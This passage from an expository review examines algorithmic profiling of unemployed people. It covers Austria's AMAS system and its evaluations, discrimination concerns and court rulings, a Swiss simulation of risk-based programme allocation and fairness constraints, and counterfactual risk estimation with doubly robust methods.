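Next, the researchers used propensity score matching to compare people who entered a programme between 2014 and 2017 with similar people who did not. They first used a regression to estimate each person's probability of entering the programme in a given month. They then paired each participant with up to four people who had nearly the same probability and had been unemployed for a similar time, but entered no programme that month. They estimated the programme's effect as the difference in later employment between participants and their matches.

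The table gives the share of people in unsubsidised work three years after the start of the programme. These results cover people who entered in 2014–2016, because the data ended in 2019. The last column shows how many more people would be in work if the AMS moved 100 places from the low to the medium group and the effects stayed the same.

| Programme | Medium group: with and without | Effect (points) | Low group: with and without | Effect (points) | Result of moving 100 places |
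|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training bought by the AMS | 50.5%, 46.0% | 4.5 | 23.8%, 21.5% | 2.3 | +2.2 |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 53.9%, 48.3% | 5.7 | 27.6%, 21.1% | 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Temporary jobs in public and non-profit organisations | 43.1%, 38.7% | 4.4 | 24.0%, 18.4% | 5.6 | −1.2 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with all unemployed people | 66.1%, 47.8% | 18.3 | 49.0%, 25.1% | 23.9 | −5.6 |
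| Wage subsidies, compared with people who found unsubsidised jobs | 66.1%, 65.2% | 1.0 | 49.0%, 49.0% | 0.0 | +1.0 |

The plan's general premise does not hold, because people with poor prospects gained from training, course subsidies and temporary jobs. For two of these three programmes, their estimated gain was at least as large as that of people with medium prospects.

The evidence that they gain more is weaker. The difference between the groups is 1.2 points for temporary jobs (standard error about 0.7) and 0.8 points for course subsidies (standard error about 0.45), and neither is clearly different from zero. The difference for training is far outside the margin of error and supports the AMS. Training also had more participants than the other three programmes combined. Eppel and colleagues accept that moving training places could bring some gains. They also point out that training raised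 employment by about the same proportion in both groups (9.9% and 10.8%), but an agency with a fixed number of places should care about how many extra people end up in work.

The AMS reasoned that programmes have the largest effects in the medium group. If each programme changed everyone's log-odds equally, the medium group's results would imply gains in the low group of 3.2 points for training, 4.0 for course subsidies and 2.9 for temporary jobs. The estimates are 2.3, 6.5 and 5.6. Because the low group gained less from training than implied, that result fits the AMS's reasoning even better than equal changes in log-odds would. The results for the other two programmes, where the low group gained more than implied, do not fit it at all.

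Within both the medium and the low group, the programmes' effects differed markedly between kinds of jobseeker. Eppel and colleagues conclude that three groups are too coarse a division to guide who gets which programme.

### Two ways to measure a wage subsidy

Wage subsidies need two comparisons because a jobseeker must find an employer before receiving a subsidy. In Austria, the employer can get up to two-thirds of the gross wage and half of the non-wage costs, for at most three years.

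The first comparison is with similar unemployed people, whether or not they found a job. It attributes the whole advantage of being hired to the subsidy, which is right only if none of the subsidised jobs would have existed without the money and the records capture everything that makes some people easier to hire. The second comparison is with unemployed people who started an unsubsidised job in the same month. It assumes that every subsidised worker would have been hired anyway, so it measures only what the subsidy adds after hiring, which is almost nothing.

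The truth probably lies between the two. An earlier evaluation of Austrian subsidies in 2003–2006 estimated that about half of the subsidised jobs would have existed anyway. If that share were the same in both groups, the effect would be about 9.7 points in the medium group and 12 in the low group. The effect would remain larger in the low group unless more than about 85% of the jobs would have existed anyway. Eppel and colleagues add that, without a subsidy, employers are more likely to hire people with medium prospects than those with low prospects, which would widen the difference.

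The first comparison may exaggerate the effect of the subsidy more in the low group than in the medium group. In the low group, people who found a job without a subsidy were also much more likely to be in work three years later than similar unemployed people in general (49% against 25%). The gap was smaller in the medium group (65% against 48%). Part of the difference may be the benefit of having a job. But a long-term unemployed person who persuades an employer to hire her may also have advantages that aren't recorded, and she may differ from the rest of her group more than a medium-group client who finds a job does.

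### What matching leaves uncertain

The same problem affects the other programmes to a lesser degree. Matching removes only differences recorded in the data. The Austrian data are unusually rich, covering 15 years of employment history, earnings, sick pay, earlier programmes and contacts with the AMS, but not motivation or a caseworker's impression of a client. Confounding by these unmeasured factors would distort the comparison between groups only if it were stronger in one of them. This is most likely for course subsidies, because clients choose these courses themselves, and someone with poor prospects who finds her own course may be especially determined compared with others in her group.

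Other features of the study limit what it can say about the plan:

- The people compared with participants could enter a programme in a later month, so the estimates show the effect of starting now and not that of never taking part.
- The sample leaves out people with refugee status or similar protection, although the AMS expected many refugees to fall into the low group.
- The study covers the medium and low groups, so it does not test whether programmes are wasted on people with good prospects.
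- It compares effects and not costs, and it does not compare the old programmes with the outside counselling that would have replaced them.

The AMS could therefore still have saved money if the new counselling was nearly as good and much cheaper. But it could not justify the change by saying that the old programmes did not work for people with poor prospects.

WIFO's wording has varied. The summary of an earlier study, *The Suitability of AMS Profiling as an Instrument*, said that the change would probably not increase effectiveness as hoped. The 2025 working paper said that it would not, and that employment programmes had a stronger impact on people with poor prospects. The wording of the later published version, *Algorithmic Profiling*, fits the figures best. It makes a weaker claim, finding "no systematic evidence" that programmes are less effective for people with low prospects than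 for those with medium ones.

The study also found that all four programmes raised employment mainly by keeping people in the labour force, and did much less to reduce unemployment. Participants who would otherwise have stopped looking for work kept looking, and some found it. An evaluation that counted only how many people were still registered as unemployed would have missed most of the benefit.

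### Past programmes inside the scores

Achterhold and colleagues note that AMAS scores, like those of other profiling models, rest on the assumption that caseworkers will keep assigning programmes as before. The WIFO data give a rough idea of how much this matters. Among unemployed people who did not start training in a given month, about 15% had taken vocational training in the previous two years, 7% had received a course subsidy, 7% a wage subsidy or top-up, and 4% a temporary job. Multiplying these shares by the programmes' estimated effects for the low group, using the higher estimate for wage subsidies, gives a total of less than three percentage points. The true figure is probably lower, because AMAS counts work within two years and participants lose part of that time to the lock-in effect.

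Past programmes therefore probably raised the average recorded chance of finding work only slightly. The more serious mistake was to assume that people with a low chance of finding work would benefit little from help.

A model can correctly predict poor job prospects even for people whom support has helped. Austria's Ombudsman Board, which investigates complaints about public authorities, argued instead that if the model's predictions of poor prospects were correct, the AMS's support had not improved those prospects. In the low group, 24.0% of people who had taken a temporary job were in work three years later, compared with 18.4% of matched people who had not. A forecast of 24% for the participants would have been correct, even though the programme had raised their chance of being in work by nearly a third.

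AMAS also used past programme participation directly, as one of its thirteen characteristics. In the published version for young adults, every kind of past programme lowers the predicted chance of employment. The weight is −0.48 for support measures, −0.31 for training and −0.13 for subsidised employment, compared with −0.82 for a health impairment. Yet the matched comparisons found that training and subsidised jobs raise employment. Selection probably explains the difference, because people whom a programme helped into work are less likely to register again. If the AMS had once sent an older client on a course, the negative weight could push her below the 25% line and, under the Austrian rule, exclude her from the next course.

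### Gender, care duties and citizenship

Most of the public criticism concerned discrimination. The example in the published method document gave women a weight of −0.14, and people from outside the EU also had lower predicted job prospects. Care duties counted against women but not men. The head of the AMS defended this, saying the data showed that care duties had very little effect on men's prospects. The AMS maintained that the model reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market and did not itself discriminate.

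Allhutter and colleagues reply that a model that accurately reflects discrimination can still make it worse. People whom employers already discriminate against are more likely to be placed in the low group and get less help, and retraining the model on the results could lower their scores further. The researchers also object that the categories are crude. One yes-or-no item covers every kind of health problem, and the published model adds up separate deductions for being a woman, over 50 and an immigrant without accounting for how these disadvantages interact. A policy of equal spending on women and men might have reduced these effects, but it had recently ended.

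The AMS made one good argument against relying on caseworkers instead of the model when it told the Ombudsman Board that caseworkers' assessments of clients were generally more pessimistic than the model's.

A negative weight can help or harm a woman, depending on her score. If it moves her from the high group to the medium group, she gains access to more programmes, but if it moves her from medium to low, she loses that access. In WIFO's reconstruction, the medium group had the highest proportion of women, so the plan might have favoured women on average while harming those near the bottom of the scale, such as older women with care duties. Nobody has published how many women would have gained or lost.

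Achterhold and colleagues were the first to test the model on real jobseekers. They applied the published weights for young adults to 678 people under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014, and kept 30% of them for the test. The model has no low category for this age group, so it could only place people in the high or medium group. It was wrong about a third of the time, which is no better than putting everyone in the medium group, since about two-thirds of the sample did not reach three months of work within seven months. Only half of the people it placed in the high group reached three months of work, although the AMS's documentation had reported 73%.

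The errors also disadvantaged women, though not in the way critics had expected. Young women in the sample found work more often than young men, and the model exaggerated the difference. In this version, being female raises the score by 0.20, while having a child lowers a woman's score by 1.05. The reported figures imply that the model put about 21% of women and 2% of men in the high group. Among people who did not find enough work, the share wrongly placed in that group was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. These people would have lost access to programmes. Adjusting the predictions separately for each sex cut the gap to 4 points, but then only 38% of the people placed in the high group found enough work.

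These numbers come from a very small test in which the model placed only about 20 people in the high group. The researchers also had to use having a child as a stand-in for care duties. The result shows that the direction of bias can differ between versions of the same system, but it does not measure how AMAS would have affected women across Austria. The study did not test citizenship, so the complaint about immigrants remains plausible but unmeasured.

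### The courts and the end of the project

The AMS announced the system in October 2018, began a test phase the following month and, after delays, planned to use it nationwide from 2021. On 19 August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited it because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS, but the authority appealed, and the Supreme Administrative Court found it was still unclear whether the calculated chances largely determined caseworkers' decisions. If they did, the AMS would need a specific law to permit the system, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing.

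The Federal Administrative Court ruled on 1 September 2025 that AMAS does not breach the GDPR, according to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that studies work and living conditions. The news site PPC Land reports that the court found advisers always interviewed clients before assessing their prospects, were trained to make that assessment themselves, and could correct the model's value when they disagreed with it.

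The system was lawful because advisers made their own decisions, but it could shift money between groups only if advisers usually followed it. Allhutter and colleagues doubted that overworked advisers would often overrule a calculation they could not check, and cited a similar Polish system in which staff hardly ever changed the result. The case did not depend on whether people with poor prospects benefit from programmes, so the ruling was not an endorsement of the rule that AMAS was meant to support. A later section describes a simulation of such a rule on Swiss data.

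As of late 2026, the ban no longer stands, but the AMS has no system left to use. It had to delete all data connected with AMAS after the ban, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the project is over for good.

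## A Swiss simulation of allocation by risk score

Austria's plan to direct programmes by predicted job prospects never went into full use, so nobody could observe its effect on unemployment. Zezulka and Genin (2024) used Swiss records to estimate what a similar rule would have achieved, and compared it with the Flemish practice of putting people at the highest risk first. They also asked how much an agency gains by choosing programmes according to their estimated effects, and whether a score adjusted to treat women and men alike leads to more equal results.

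### The jobseekers and their programmes

The records cover 100,120 people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in 2003. Swiss caseworkers decide who takes which programme and can penalise people who refuse. Zezulka and Genin kept only the German-speaking cantons, because practice differs between language regions. They looked at the first programme assigned within six months of registration. They defined long-term unemployment as 12 continuous months of unemployment after the programme began.

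People who took no programme have no start date, and some of them found work before a caseworker could assign them to a programme. Counting these people would make taking no programme look more effective than it is. The researchers therefore gave each non-participant an estimated start date and dropped the 5,076 who had found work before it. They trained the models on half of the remaining 64,296 people and tested the rules on the other 32,148.

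The table shows how many of the 64,296 people took each programme, how many of those participants became long-term unemployed, and the estimated effect of the programme compared with no programme. The effect is an average over everyone in the test half, whether or not they took the programme.

| Programme | People | Became long-term unemployed | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47,631 | 41% | |
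| Job search course | 11,610 | 43% | +3.4 |
| Language course | 1,504 | 47% | −5.3 |
| Personality training | 1,177 | 37% | −1.8 |
| Computer course | 905 | 28% | −11.4 |
| Vocational training | 858 | 29% | −11.1 |
| Employment programme (work outside the regular job market) | 611 | 43% | +1.8 |

Job search courses accounted for 70% of all places and, on average, made long-term unemployment more likely. If the average effects held for participants, these courses caused about 200 cases of long-term unemployment in the test half, while the four helpful programmes together prevented fewer than 150.

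The language courses show why the raw rates mislead. Their participants did worse than people without a programme, but two-thirds of them were foreigners and their past incomes were low, and after adjustment the courses appear to help. The adjustment uses two models. One predicts a person's risk under each option, and the other predicts her chance of receiving that option. For people who took the programme, the method adds a correction to the predicted risk:

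predicted risk + (actual outcome − predicted risk) / chance of taking the programme.

For everyone else, it uses the predicted risk alone. Suppose a woman had a 2% chance of getting a computer course, took it, and became long-term unemployed although the model had predicted a 30% risk. Her value is 0.3 + 0.7/0.02 = 35.3, although a person's risk cannot exceed 1. Her prediction error is multiplied by 50 because only about one in fifty similar people would get the course, and over a large group such values average out. The average is right if either of the two models is right, so statisticians call the method doubly robust. A final model then smooths the values into an estimate for each person and programme.

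These estimates are less certain than the paper suggests. It gives the effect of vocational training a standard error of 0.06 percentage points. But only 858 people took this training, so even the share of them who became long-term unemployed has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With a realistic margin of error, the large benefits of computer courses and vocational training would still be distinguishable from zero, but the effects of personality training and employment programmes might not be.

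Knaus (2020), in *Double Machine Learning based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness*, analysed nearly the same jobseekers and also found that job search courses reduced employment, by about one month over 31 months. Computer, vocational and language courses increased it by roughly three months. However, the estimated start dates may still leave some bias against every programme. Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2024), in *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment*, also estimate start dates for later Swiss jobseekers and warn that people in the comparison group may remain more likely to leave unemployment after their assumed start date.

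### Predicting outcomes under a new rule

An agency knows how many women and men became long-term unemployed under its old practice. Before it introduces a new rule, it would like to know what those rates will become. Zezulka and Genin prove a theorem that gives the answer from old data under five assumptions. Let a stand for a person's gender, x for her other characteristics and d for the option she receives, which may be no programme. Then

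P_new(Y = 1 | a) = the sum, over all x and d, of P_old(Y = 1 | a, x, d) × P_old(x | a) × P_new(d | a, x).

The first factor is the old rate of long-term unemployment among people of that gender with those characteristics who received that option. The second is the share of that gender who have those characteristics. Only the third is new, and it describes which people the proposed rule would assign to which option. The agency has to supply this third factor, and it can do so if the rule is clear enough.

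In group A from the second section, half took training and had a 40% risk, and the other half took nothing and had a 60% risk. If a new rule assigns 80% of the group to training, the theorem predicts a rate of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%.

The assumptions are:

- Consistency: a person's recorded outcome is her outcome under the option she received.
- No unmeasured confounding: among people with the same recorded characteristics, nothing else influenced both the option they got and how they fared. This has to hold before and after the change.
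- No unprecedented decisions: the new rule gives an option only to kinds of people who sometimes received it before.
- Stable outcomes: for people with given characteristics, the risk under each option stays the same.
- No feedback: the new rule does not change the mix of people who become unemployed.

The third assumption rules out predictions about training for group B, because nobody in that group had taken it. The second assumption is the strongest, but the Swiss data make it more believable than usual because they include the caseworker's rating of each client's employability and caseworkers' answers to a survey about their methods.

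Zezulka and Genin call the fourth assumption "Stable CATE", meaning stable average programme effects, but their formula requires more than stable effects. If a recession raised everyone's risk by ten points, with or without a course, the effect of the course would be unchanged but the prediction would be ten points too low. They reply that they aim to isolate the effect of the rule, not to forecast the economy. They accept that the fifth assumption is strictly false, since some people whom a programme helps into work will lose their jobs again, but they expect this to matter little because the employed far outnumber the unemployed.

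The fourth assumption is harder to defend when programmes expand greatly. If a computer course helps its participants partly by letting them take jobs that others would have got, the benefit shrinks as more people take the course. The simulation multiplies the number of places by up to five and assumes that the effects stay the same.

### The simulated rules

Zezulka and Genin first built a risk score with a form of logistic regression. Its 29 inputs describe the jobseeker and the local economy. They exclude all information about caseworkers because an agency would not have caseworkers' assessments at registration. The score classified 64% of people correctly, which is typical for such models but only slightly better than the 59% achieved by predicting that nobody would become long-term unemployed.

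They then ordered all 32,148 people in the test half by two rules. The highest-risk-first rule serves people from the highest risk score to the lowest. The middle-first rule starts at the 70th percentile of risk and works down to the 30th, then serves everyone else in random order. The middle-first rule is simpler than the Austrian plan, which used two scores and fixed thresholds.

Each person in line then received a programme that still had places. In one version, it was the programme with the best estimated effect for that person, as if caseworkers were excellent at matching clients to courses. In the other, it was chosen at random. The two versions are meant as upper and lower bounds on what real caseworkers would achieve. Random choice is not strictly a lower bound, because caseworkers can do worse than chance. Knaus found that the people caseworkers had sent to language courses gained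 1.5 months less employment from them than the average jobseeker would have.

The table gives the resulting rates of long-term unemployment and two gaps: how much higher the rate is for women than for men, and for non-citizens than for citizens. "Places × 5" means that every programme has five times as many places.

| Who goes first | Programme | Rate | Gender gap | Citizenship gap | Rate, places × 5 | Gender gap, places × 5 |
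|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | Caseworker's choice | 41.4% | 3.9 | 15.8 | | |
| Highest risk | Best | 38.6% | 3.2 | 9.5 | 34.6% | 0.9 |
| Middle | Best | 38.6% | 3.4 | 9.7 | 34.6% | 1.2 |
| Highest risk | Random | 40.0% | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3% | 2.2 |
| Middle | Random | 40.2% | 3.7 | 11.7 | 38.3% | 2.4 |

The two priority rules lead to the same rate of long-term unemployment when people get their best programme, and to almost the same rate when they do not. The simulation therefore does not support the hawkish argument that serving people with middling prospects prevents more long-term unemployment. The highest-risk-first rule also leaves slightly smaller gaps between groups. It most helps married non-citizens, who tend to have the worst outcomes, while the middle-first rule does slightly better for groups with better average outcomes.

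The choice of programme matters much more. Giving people their best programme instead of a random one lowers long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points, or nearly 500 people in the test half. With five times as many places, the gain rises to 3.7 points, mainly because the best courses were so small. Vocational and computer courses originally had only 869 places between them in the test half. After the expansion there are more places than jobseekers, so everyone can get one, and the order in which people are assigned affects only who gets the best courses.

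Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues criticise this line of research for treating most features of an allocation problem as fixed, when an agency could also collect more data or increase its screening capacity. The criticism applies only partly here, because the simulation varies the number of places. In the simulation, that number matters far more than who gets priority.

The 38.6% figure is uncertain. At the average effects, closing every job search and employment place would have avoided about 207 cases, or 0.6 percentage points, and the helpful courses were already full. Most of the fall from 41.4% must therefore come from estimated differences between individuals, which are the least reliable part of the simulation, or from a mismatch in measurement, since 41.4% is a recorded rate and the others are averages of model estimates. Such a mismatch may also explain why random choice appears to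 beat actual practice by more than a point with no added places. Comparisons between the simulated rules are safer because their rates are all model estimates.

Even the 1.5 points are probably too high, because the simulation uses the same estimates to choose each person's programme and to judge the result, so overestimates count as successes. The New York study of reminders avoided this by judging each policy on students' actual outcomes. Zezulka and Genin say they did not account for uncertainty in the individual estimates. They also note that a real agency may have to decide as people arrive, and that their approach ignores what jobseekers want.

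### Why a fairer score left a larger gap

Before any adjustment, the score labelled more women than men as likely to become long-term unemployed. Among people who did become long-term unemployed, the share it had flagged was 17 percentage points higher for women than for men. Under many proposals for fair machine learning, these differences would count as defects. One proposal, equal opportunity, requires a model to flag the same share of women and men among those who go on to have the bad outcome, while another, statistical parity, requires the same share among all women and all men.

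Zezulka and Genin trained two more scores that came close to meeting these conditions. The equal opportunity score cut the 17-point difference to 4 and was just as accurate overall. They then ran the simulation again. These are the results when the highest-risk people go first and get their best programme:

| Score | Women | Men | Gender gap | Gender gap, places × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 | 0.9 |
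| Statistical parity | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The adjusted scores leave women further behind. Women were at higher risk, so the unadjusted score moved more of them ahead in the queue, while the effective courses still had places. The adjustment makes women's scores more like men's by underestimating women's risk, and places on those courses are then split about evenly between women and men.

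Suppose 100 women have an average risk of long-term unemployment of 50%, 100 men have an average risk of 40%, and a course with 40 places lowers each participant's risk by 25 percentage points. If the unadjusted score gives 28 places to women and 12 to men, the rate falls to 43% for women and 37% for men, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If an adjusted score gives each sex 20 places, the rates are 45% and 35%, and the gap is still 10 points. Either way, 80 people in total become long-term unemployed.

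The Swiss results also show long-term unemployment shifting from men to women, with almost no change in the total. The equal opportunity score leaves about 70 more women and 70 fewer men in long-term unemployment than the unadjusted score does. With the current number of places, the overall rate is the same to a tenth of a percentage point for all three scores, whichever way the simulation assigns places. The paper's tables do not support the claim in its abstract that fairness constraints undermine efforts to lower long-term unemployment overall.

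Here, lowering women's scores leaves them with fewer places because high scores are used to give people help. The effect could be reversed at an agency that used high scores to refuse help. However, the simulated middle-first rule, which puts the riskiest 30% at the end of the line, also left a larger gender gap with the equal opportunity score (3.9 points against 3.4). Zezulka and Genin do not claim that fairness constraints always make things worse, but they argue that an agency should forecast the effect on people's outcomes before adopting one. A later section covers fairness measures defined on untreated outcomes. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), which also uses data on Swiss jobseekers, examines the fairness of the assignments and notes that research on this remains limited.

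### Had high-scoring people received ineffective courses?

The same paper raises the concern described in the first section, that people labelled high-risk may resemble those who once received ineffective programmes, but does not test it. It does not report which programmes people with high scores had taken, or how much those programmes had changed their scores. The closest it comes is comparing each person's score with their estimated risk under their best programme. The scores are usually higher, but they would be higher even if no past programme had affected anyone, because they do not assume that people get their best programme.

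Other figures from the same register suggest that the worry, as stated, does not fit Switzerland in 2003 well. Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter (2017) report in *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes* that participants in job search courses had worked 83% of the previous two years, compared with 79% for non-participants. Participants also had past incomes about 10% higher and had been unemployed less often. So the main ineffective programme went to people with slightly better work histories than those who got nothing.

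The distortion was also small on average. By the identity from the second section, all six programmes together raised recorded long-term unemployment by only about 0.2 points. If everyone in a group had taken a job search course, the group's recorded risk would have risen by 3.4 points, assuming the average effect. That could change the group's rank, but it could not make a low-risk group appear high-risk.

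Averages can hide differences between people with good and bad prospects. *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching* (Körtner and Bach, 2026) divided nearly the same jobseekers into quarters by how many months they were expected to work without a programme. The table shows the estimated effect of four programmes in months of employment.

| Programme | Worst prospects | Second quarter | Third quarter | Best prospects |
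|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational training | +6.4 | +4.3 | +2.6 | −0.1 |
| Computer course | +5.2 | +4.0 | +3.4 | +1.1 |
| Language course | +1.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| Job search course | +0.7 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −2.2 |

Job search courses did the most harm to people with the best prospects and may have slightly helped those with the worst, which is what the lock-in effect would produce. If long-term unemployment followed the same pattern, the courses raised the scores of low-risk people more than those of high-risk people. That would have narrowed the gap between the two groups' scores, whereas the worry was that the courses inflated the highest scores.

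People with the worst prospects gained the most from vocational and computer courses, which hardly anyone received. Their high risk scores probably reflect a lack of effective help more than a history of help that didn't work. Refusing them courses because of those scores would be just as mistaken.

This pattern looks more favourable to ranking by risk than the simulation, in which the two priority rules tied. The outcome measured may explain part of the difference, because a course that gets someone into work after 14 months instead of 24 adds ten months of employment but prevents no case of long-term unemployment. Some of the pattern may also be an artefact, because underestimating a person's prospects without a programme also means overestimating her gain from one.

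A direct test would need little beyond what Zezulka and Genin already produced, since they estimated each person's risk under all seven options and published their code. An analyst with access to the data could proceed as follows:

1. Sort the test half into ten groups by risk score.
2. Count how many people in each group took each programme.
3. Estimate each programme's effect on the people in that group who took it.
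4. Multiply shares by effects and add them up, which gives the number of points by which past programmes changed that group's recorded risk.
5. Rank everyone again by estimated risk without a programme, and count how many people cross the cut-off for help.

If past programmes distorted the ranking, the top groups will have taken more of the ineffective courses, the total in step 4 will be positive and largest for them, and many of them will drop below the cut-off in step 5. If few people change places, past programmes did not distort the ranking much. The small courses would limit the test's precision, because the test half has only 423 vocational trainees, or about 42 per group. The test would also miss programmes from earlier spells of unemployment, and it would still rely on the assumption that the records capture everything that influenced caseworkers' choices.

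### Swiss jobseekers ten years later

No direct replication of the simulation seems to have appeared by late 2026, but Mascolo and colleagues evaluated Swiss programmes for people who became unemployed in 2014 and 2015. Their main sample contains 113,329 citizens and permanent residents, more than half of whom started a programme within six months.

Basic courses, which include training in how to apply for jobs, still lowered employment and earnings in the third year after they began. The favourable results from 2003 did not recur. Training courses, which include language and computer courses, had no significant effect in the third year. The only programme with a positive average effect was one that the 2003 simulation did not include, a temporary wage subsidy that tops up the pay of people who accept a temporary job paying less than their benefit.

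Mascolo and colleagues also looked for simple rules that would assign people better without changing the size of any programme, but found none that improved on actual practice, although a larger wage subsidy programme could add up to half a month of employment in the third year. The result for simple rules conflicts with the 1.5 points that Zezulka and Genin attribute to better matching, though not decisively. The two studies measure different outcomes, the later one combines very different courses, and a simple rule can miss gains that a person-by-person assignment would find. Even so, an agency that had used the 2003 estimates to choose courses in 2014 might have gained little, because the effects it relied on may no longer have held.

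The later data do match the earlier data on who benefits. The programmes worked best for people from outside the EU, and the wage subsidy also helped people with less education. Neither result suggests that help is wasted on jobseekers with poor prospects.

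## Estimating risk in the absence of a programme

In the identity from the second section, recorded risk equals untreated risk plus the share treated times the programme's effect on them. The last term is zero for people who took no programme, so an agency can train its model only on past clients who took none, then apply it to everyone who registers. This counterfactual risk model predicts the outcome under one stated decision (here, no programme) rather than under caseworkers' past decisions. Coston and colleagues set out this correction for child welfare hotlines, along with a way to check the resulting scores.

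### Learning from people who took no programme

The correction works best when programme places were assigned at random. Groups A and B from the second section, with 100 people each, had the same untreated risk of 60% but recorded risks of 50% and 62%. Suppose a lottery had picked half of each group to take part in a programme. The 50 people in each group who did not take part would then be a random sample of that group, and about 30 of them would have become long-term unemployed. A model fitted to these 100 people would give both groups a score of about 60%, removing the false gap of 12 points, but it would leave half the data unused.

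Caseworkers do not assign programmes at random, so people without one usually differ from the rest. Suppose 50 of 100 jobseekers have worked recently. Without a programme, the risk of long-term unemployment is 40% for these recent workers and 80% for the others. Caseworkers put 10 of the recent workers and 40 of the others on a programme. Of the 50 people left without one, 24 (16 recent workers and 8 others) become long-term unemployed, a rate of 48%, whereas the average risk without a programme for all 100 jobseekers is 60%.

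A model that includes recent work as an input avoids this problem because it estimates the 40% and 80% rates separately. A model that lacks the input, or is too simple to use it well, needs weights. The weight for each untreated person is one divided by her chance of getting no programme. Recent workers had an 80% chance, so each gets a weight of 1.25, while people without recent work had a 20% chance and get a weight of 5. The weighted rate is (16 × 1.25 + 8 × 5) / 100 = 60%.

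Weighting made no visible difference to the hotline model, probably because Coston and colleagues had plenty of data and a flexible method. Weighting is more useful when an agency needs information to correct its records that it won't have when it scores a new client. A caseworker's rating, for example, may explain who got a course, but it does not exist on the day of registration. Boyer and colleagues show that the rating can go into the weights while the score uses only what the agency knows at registration. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, 2026) extends the idea to prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain a person's outcome with a stated probability.

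### What has to be true in a job centre

The method needs consistency, overlap and no unmeasured confounding. Consistency is doubtful when jobseekers compete for the same vacancies (see the second section). Consistency also requires "no programme" to mean roughly the same thing for everyone. In Kentucky, many claimants left benefit around the time they were sent a letter requiring them to attend job search services. If the state counted them as untreated because they never attended, their records would already include the effect of the letter.

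Overlap is easier to achieve here than in a study of programme effects, because the model only needs every kind of client to have had some chance of going without a programme. It can learn group B's untreated risk even though nobody in B ever took the training. About three-quarters of the jobseekers in the Swiss simulation took no programme, so most kinds of client should be well represented among them. Compulsory programmes are the exception, because if everyone above a cut-off has to attend, there are no records of how such people manage without the programme. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where treatment was nearly certain, since staff already know what to do with them. This is less satisfactory for an employment service, which may want to know whether those people needed the programme at all.

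The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is the most likely to fail. Suppose half of a group is motivated and has an untreated risk of 50%, and the other half is unmotivated and has an untreated risk of 70%. The group's average is 60%. Caseworkers notice motivation in interviews but do not record it, and they send all the motivated people and nobody else to training. The untreated records contain only unmotivated people, so the model predicts 70% for the whole group. More records or weighting would not correct this, because participants and non-participants have identical recorded characteristics.

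The size of this error follows from averaging over the two halves:

estimated − true untreated risk = share treated × (untreated risk of non-participants − untreated risk of participants).

In the example, the repaired score's error is 0.5 × (70 − 50) = 10 points. The error in an ordinary risk score is the share treated times the programme's effect. Since both errors contain the same share, the repaired score is more accurate than the ordinary one only if the hidden difference between participants and non-participants is smaller than the programme's effect. If the training had no effect, the ordinary score would be exactly right at 60%, and the repaired score would be 10 points too high.

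This is a serious limitation for employment services. Swiss job search courses raised long-term unemployment by an estimated 3.4 points, so a hidden difference of 4 points would be enough for the correction to add more error than it removes. An agency can reduce the danger by recording what its caseworkers know, as the Swiss service did with its ratings of employability, but it cannot test whether it has recorded enough.

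### Why ordinary validation can prefer the wrong model

As the second section explained, a correct model of untreated risk can look worse than an uncorrected one when both are tested against recorded outcomes. For groups A and B, the uncorrected scores of 50% and 62% have an average squared error of 0.243 against recorded outcomes, compared with 0.248 for the correct scores of 60%. Against the outcomes people would have had without a programme, the correct scores have the lower error, at 0.240 compared with 0.245.

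Boyer and colleagues produced a larger reversal in a simulation where about half of the people took a treatment that lowered a numerical outcome. Because they had generated the data, they also knew each model's true error in a world without treatment.

| Model | Error against recorded outcomes | True error without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to everyone | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Fitted to untreated people, with weights | 5.5 | 1.0 |

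A developer who relied on recorded outcomes would choose the model whose true error was more than three times that of the alternative. When the researchers tested the models only on untreated people, weighted to resemble everyone, the estimated errors matched the true ones.

Testing a model on untreated people without weights can also mislead. Coston and colleagues point out that hotline staff more often investigate families with a history of abuse. These families have longer files, which may make their risk easier to predict. A model's accuracy on the calls that staff did not investigate may therefore differ from its accuracy on the calls they did.

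Their solution is a doubly robust estimator, a relative of the one in the Swiss simulation. For the average untreated risk of n people, it is

(1/n) × the sum, over all people i, of { s₀(Xᵢ) + [(1 − Dᵢ) / (1 − π(Xᵢ))] × (Yᵢ − s₀(Xᵢ)) }.

- s₀(Xᵢ) is the person's untreated risk as predicted by a model fitted to untreated people. Everyone gets this value, participants included.
- Yᵢ − s₀(Xᵢ) is the difference between her recorded outcome and that prediction.
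- 1 − Dᵢ is 1 for people without a programme and 0 for participants. It keeps out participants' recorded outcomes, which the programme may have changed.
- π(Xᵢ) is the estimated chance that someone like her got a programme, so 1 − π(Xᵢ) is the chance that she got none. Dividing by it lets each untreated person stand in for similar people who took part.

Among the 100 jobseekers with and without recent work, a model might correctly predict a 40% risk for the recent workers but predict only 70% for the others, whose true risk is 80%. The predictions alone average 55%. The 10 untreated people without recent work did worse than predicted by 10 points on average, and each has a weight of 5, so the correction adds 10 × 5 × 10 / 100 = 5 points and gives the correct 60%. If the predictions had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero and the weights would not have changed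 the estimate. If both are wrong, some error remains. For example, these predictions with a weight of 2 for everyone would give an estimate of 57%.

To evaluate a score, the analyst replaces each person's recorded outcome with their value from the curly brackets. If the score is well calibrated, the average value among people with scores near 60% should also be near 60%. The average among people labelled high-risk estimates the share of them who would have become long-term unemployed without help.

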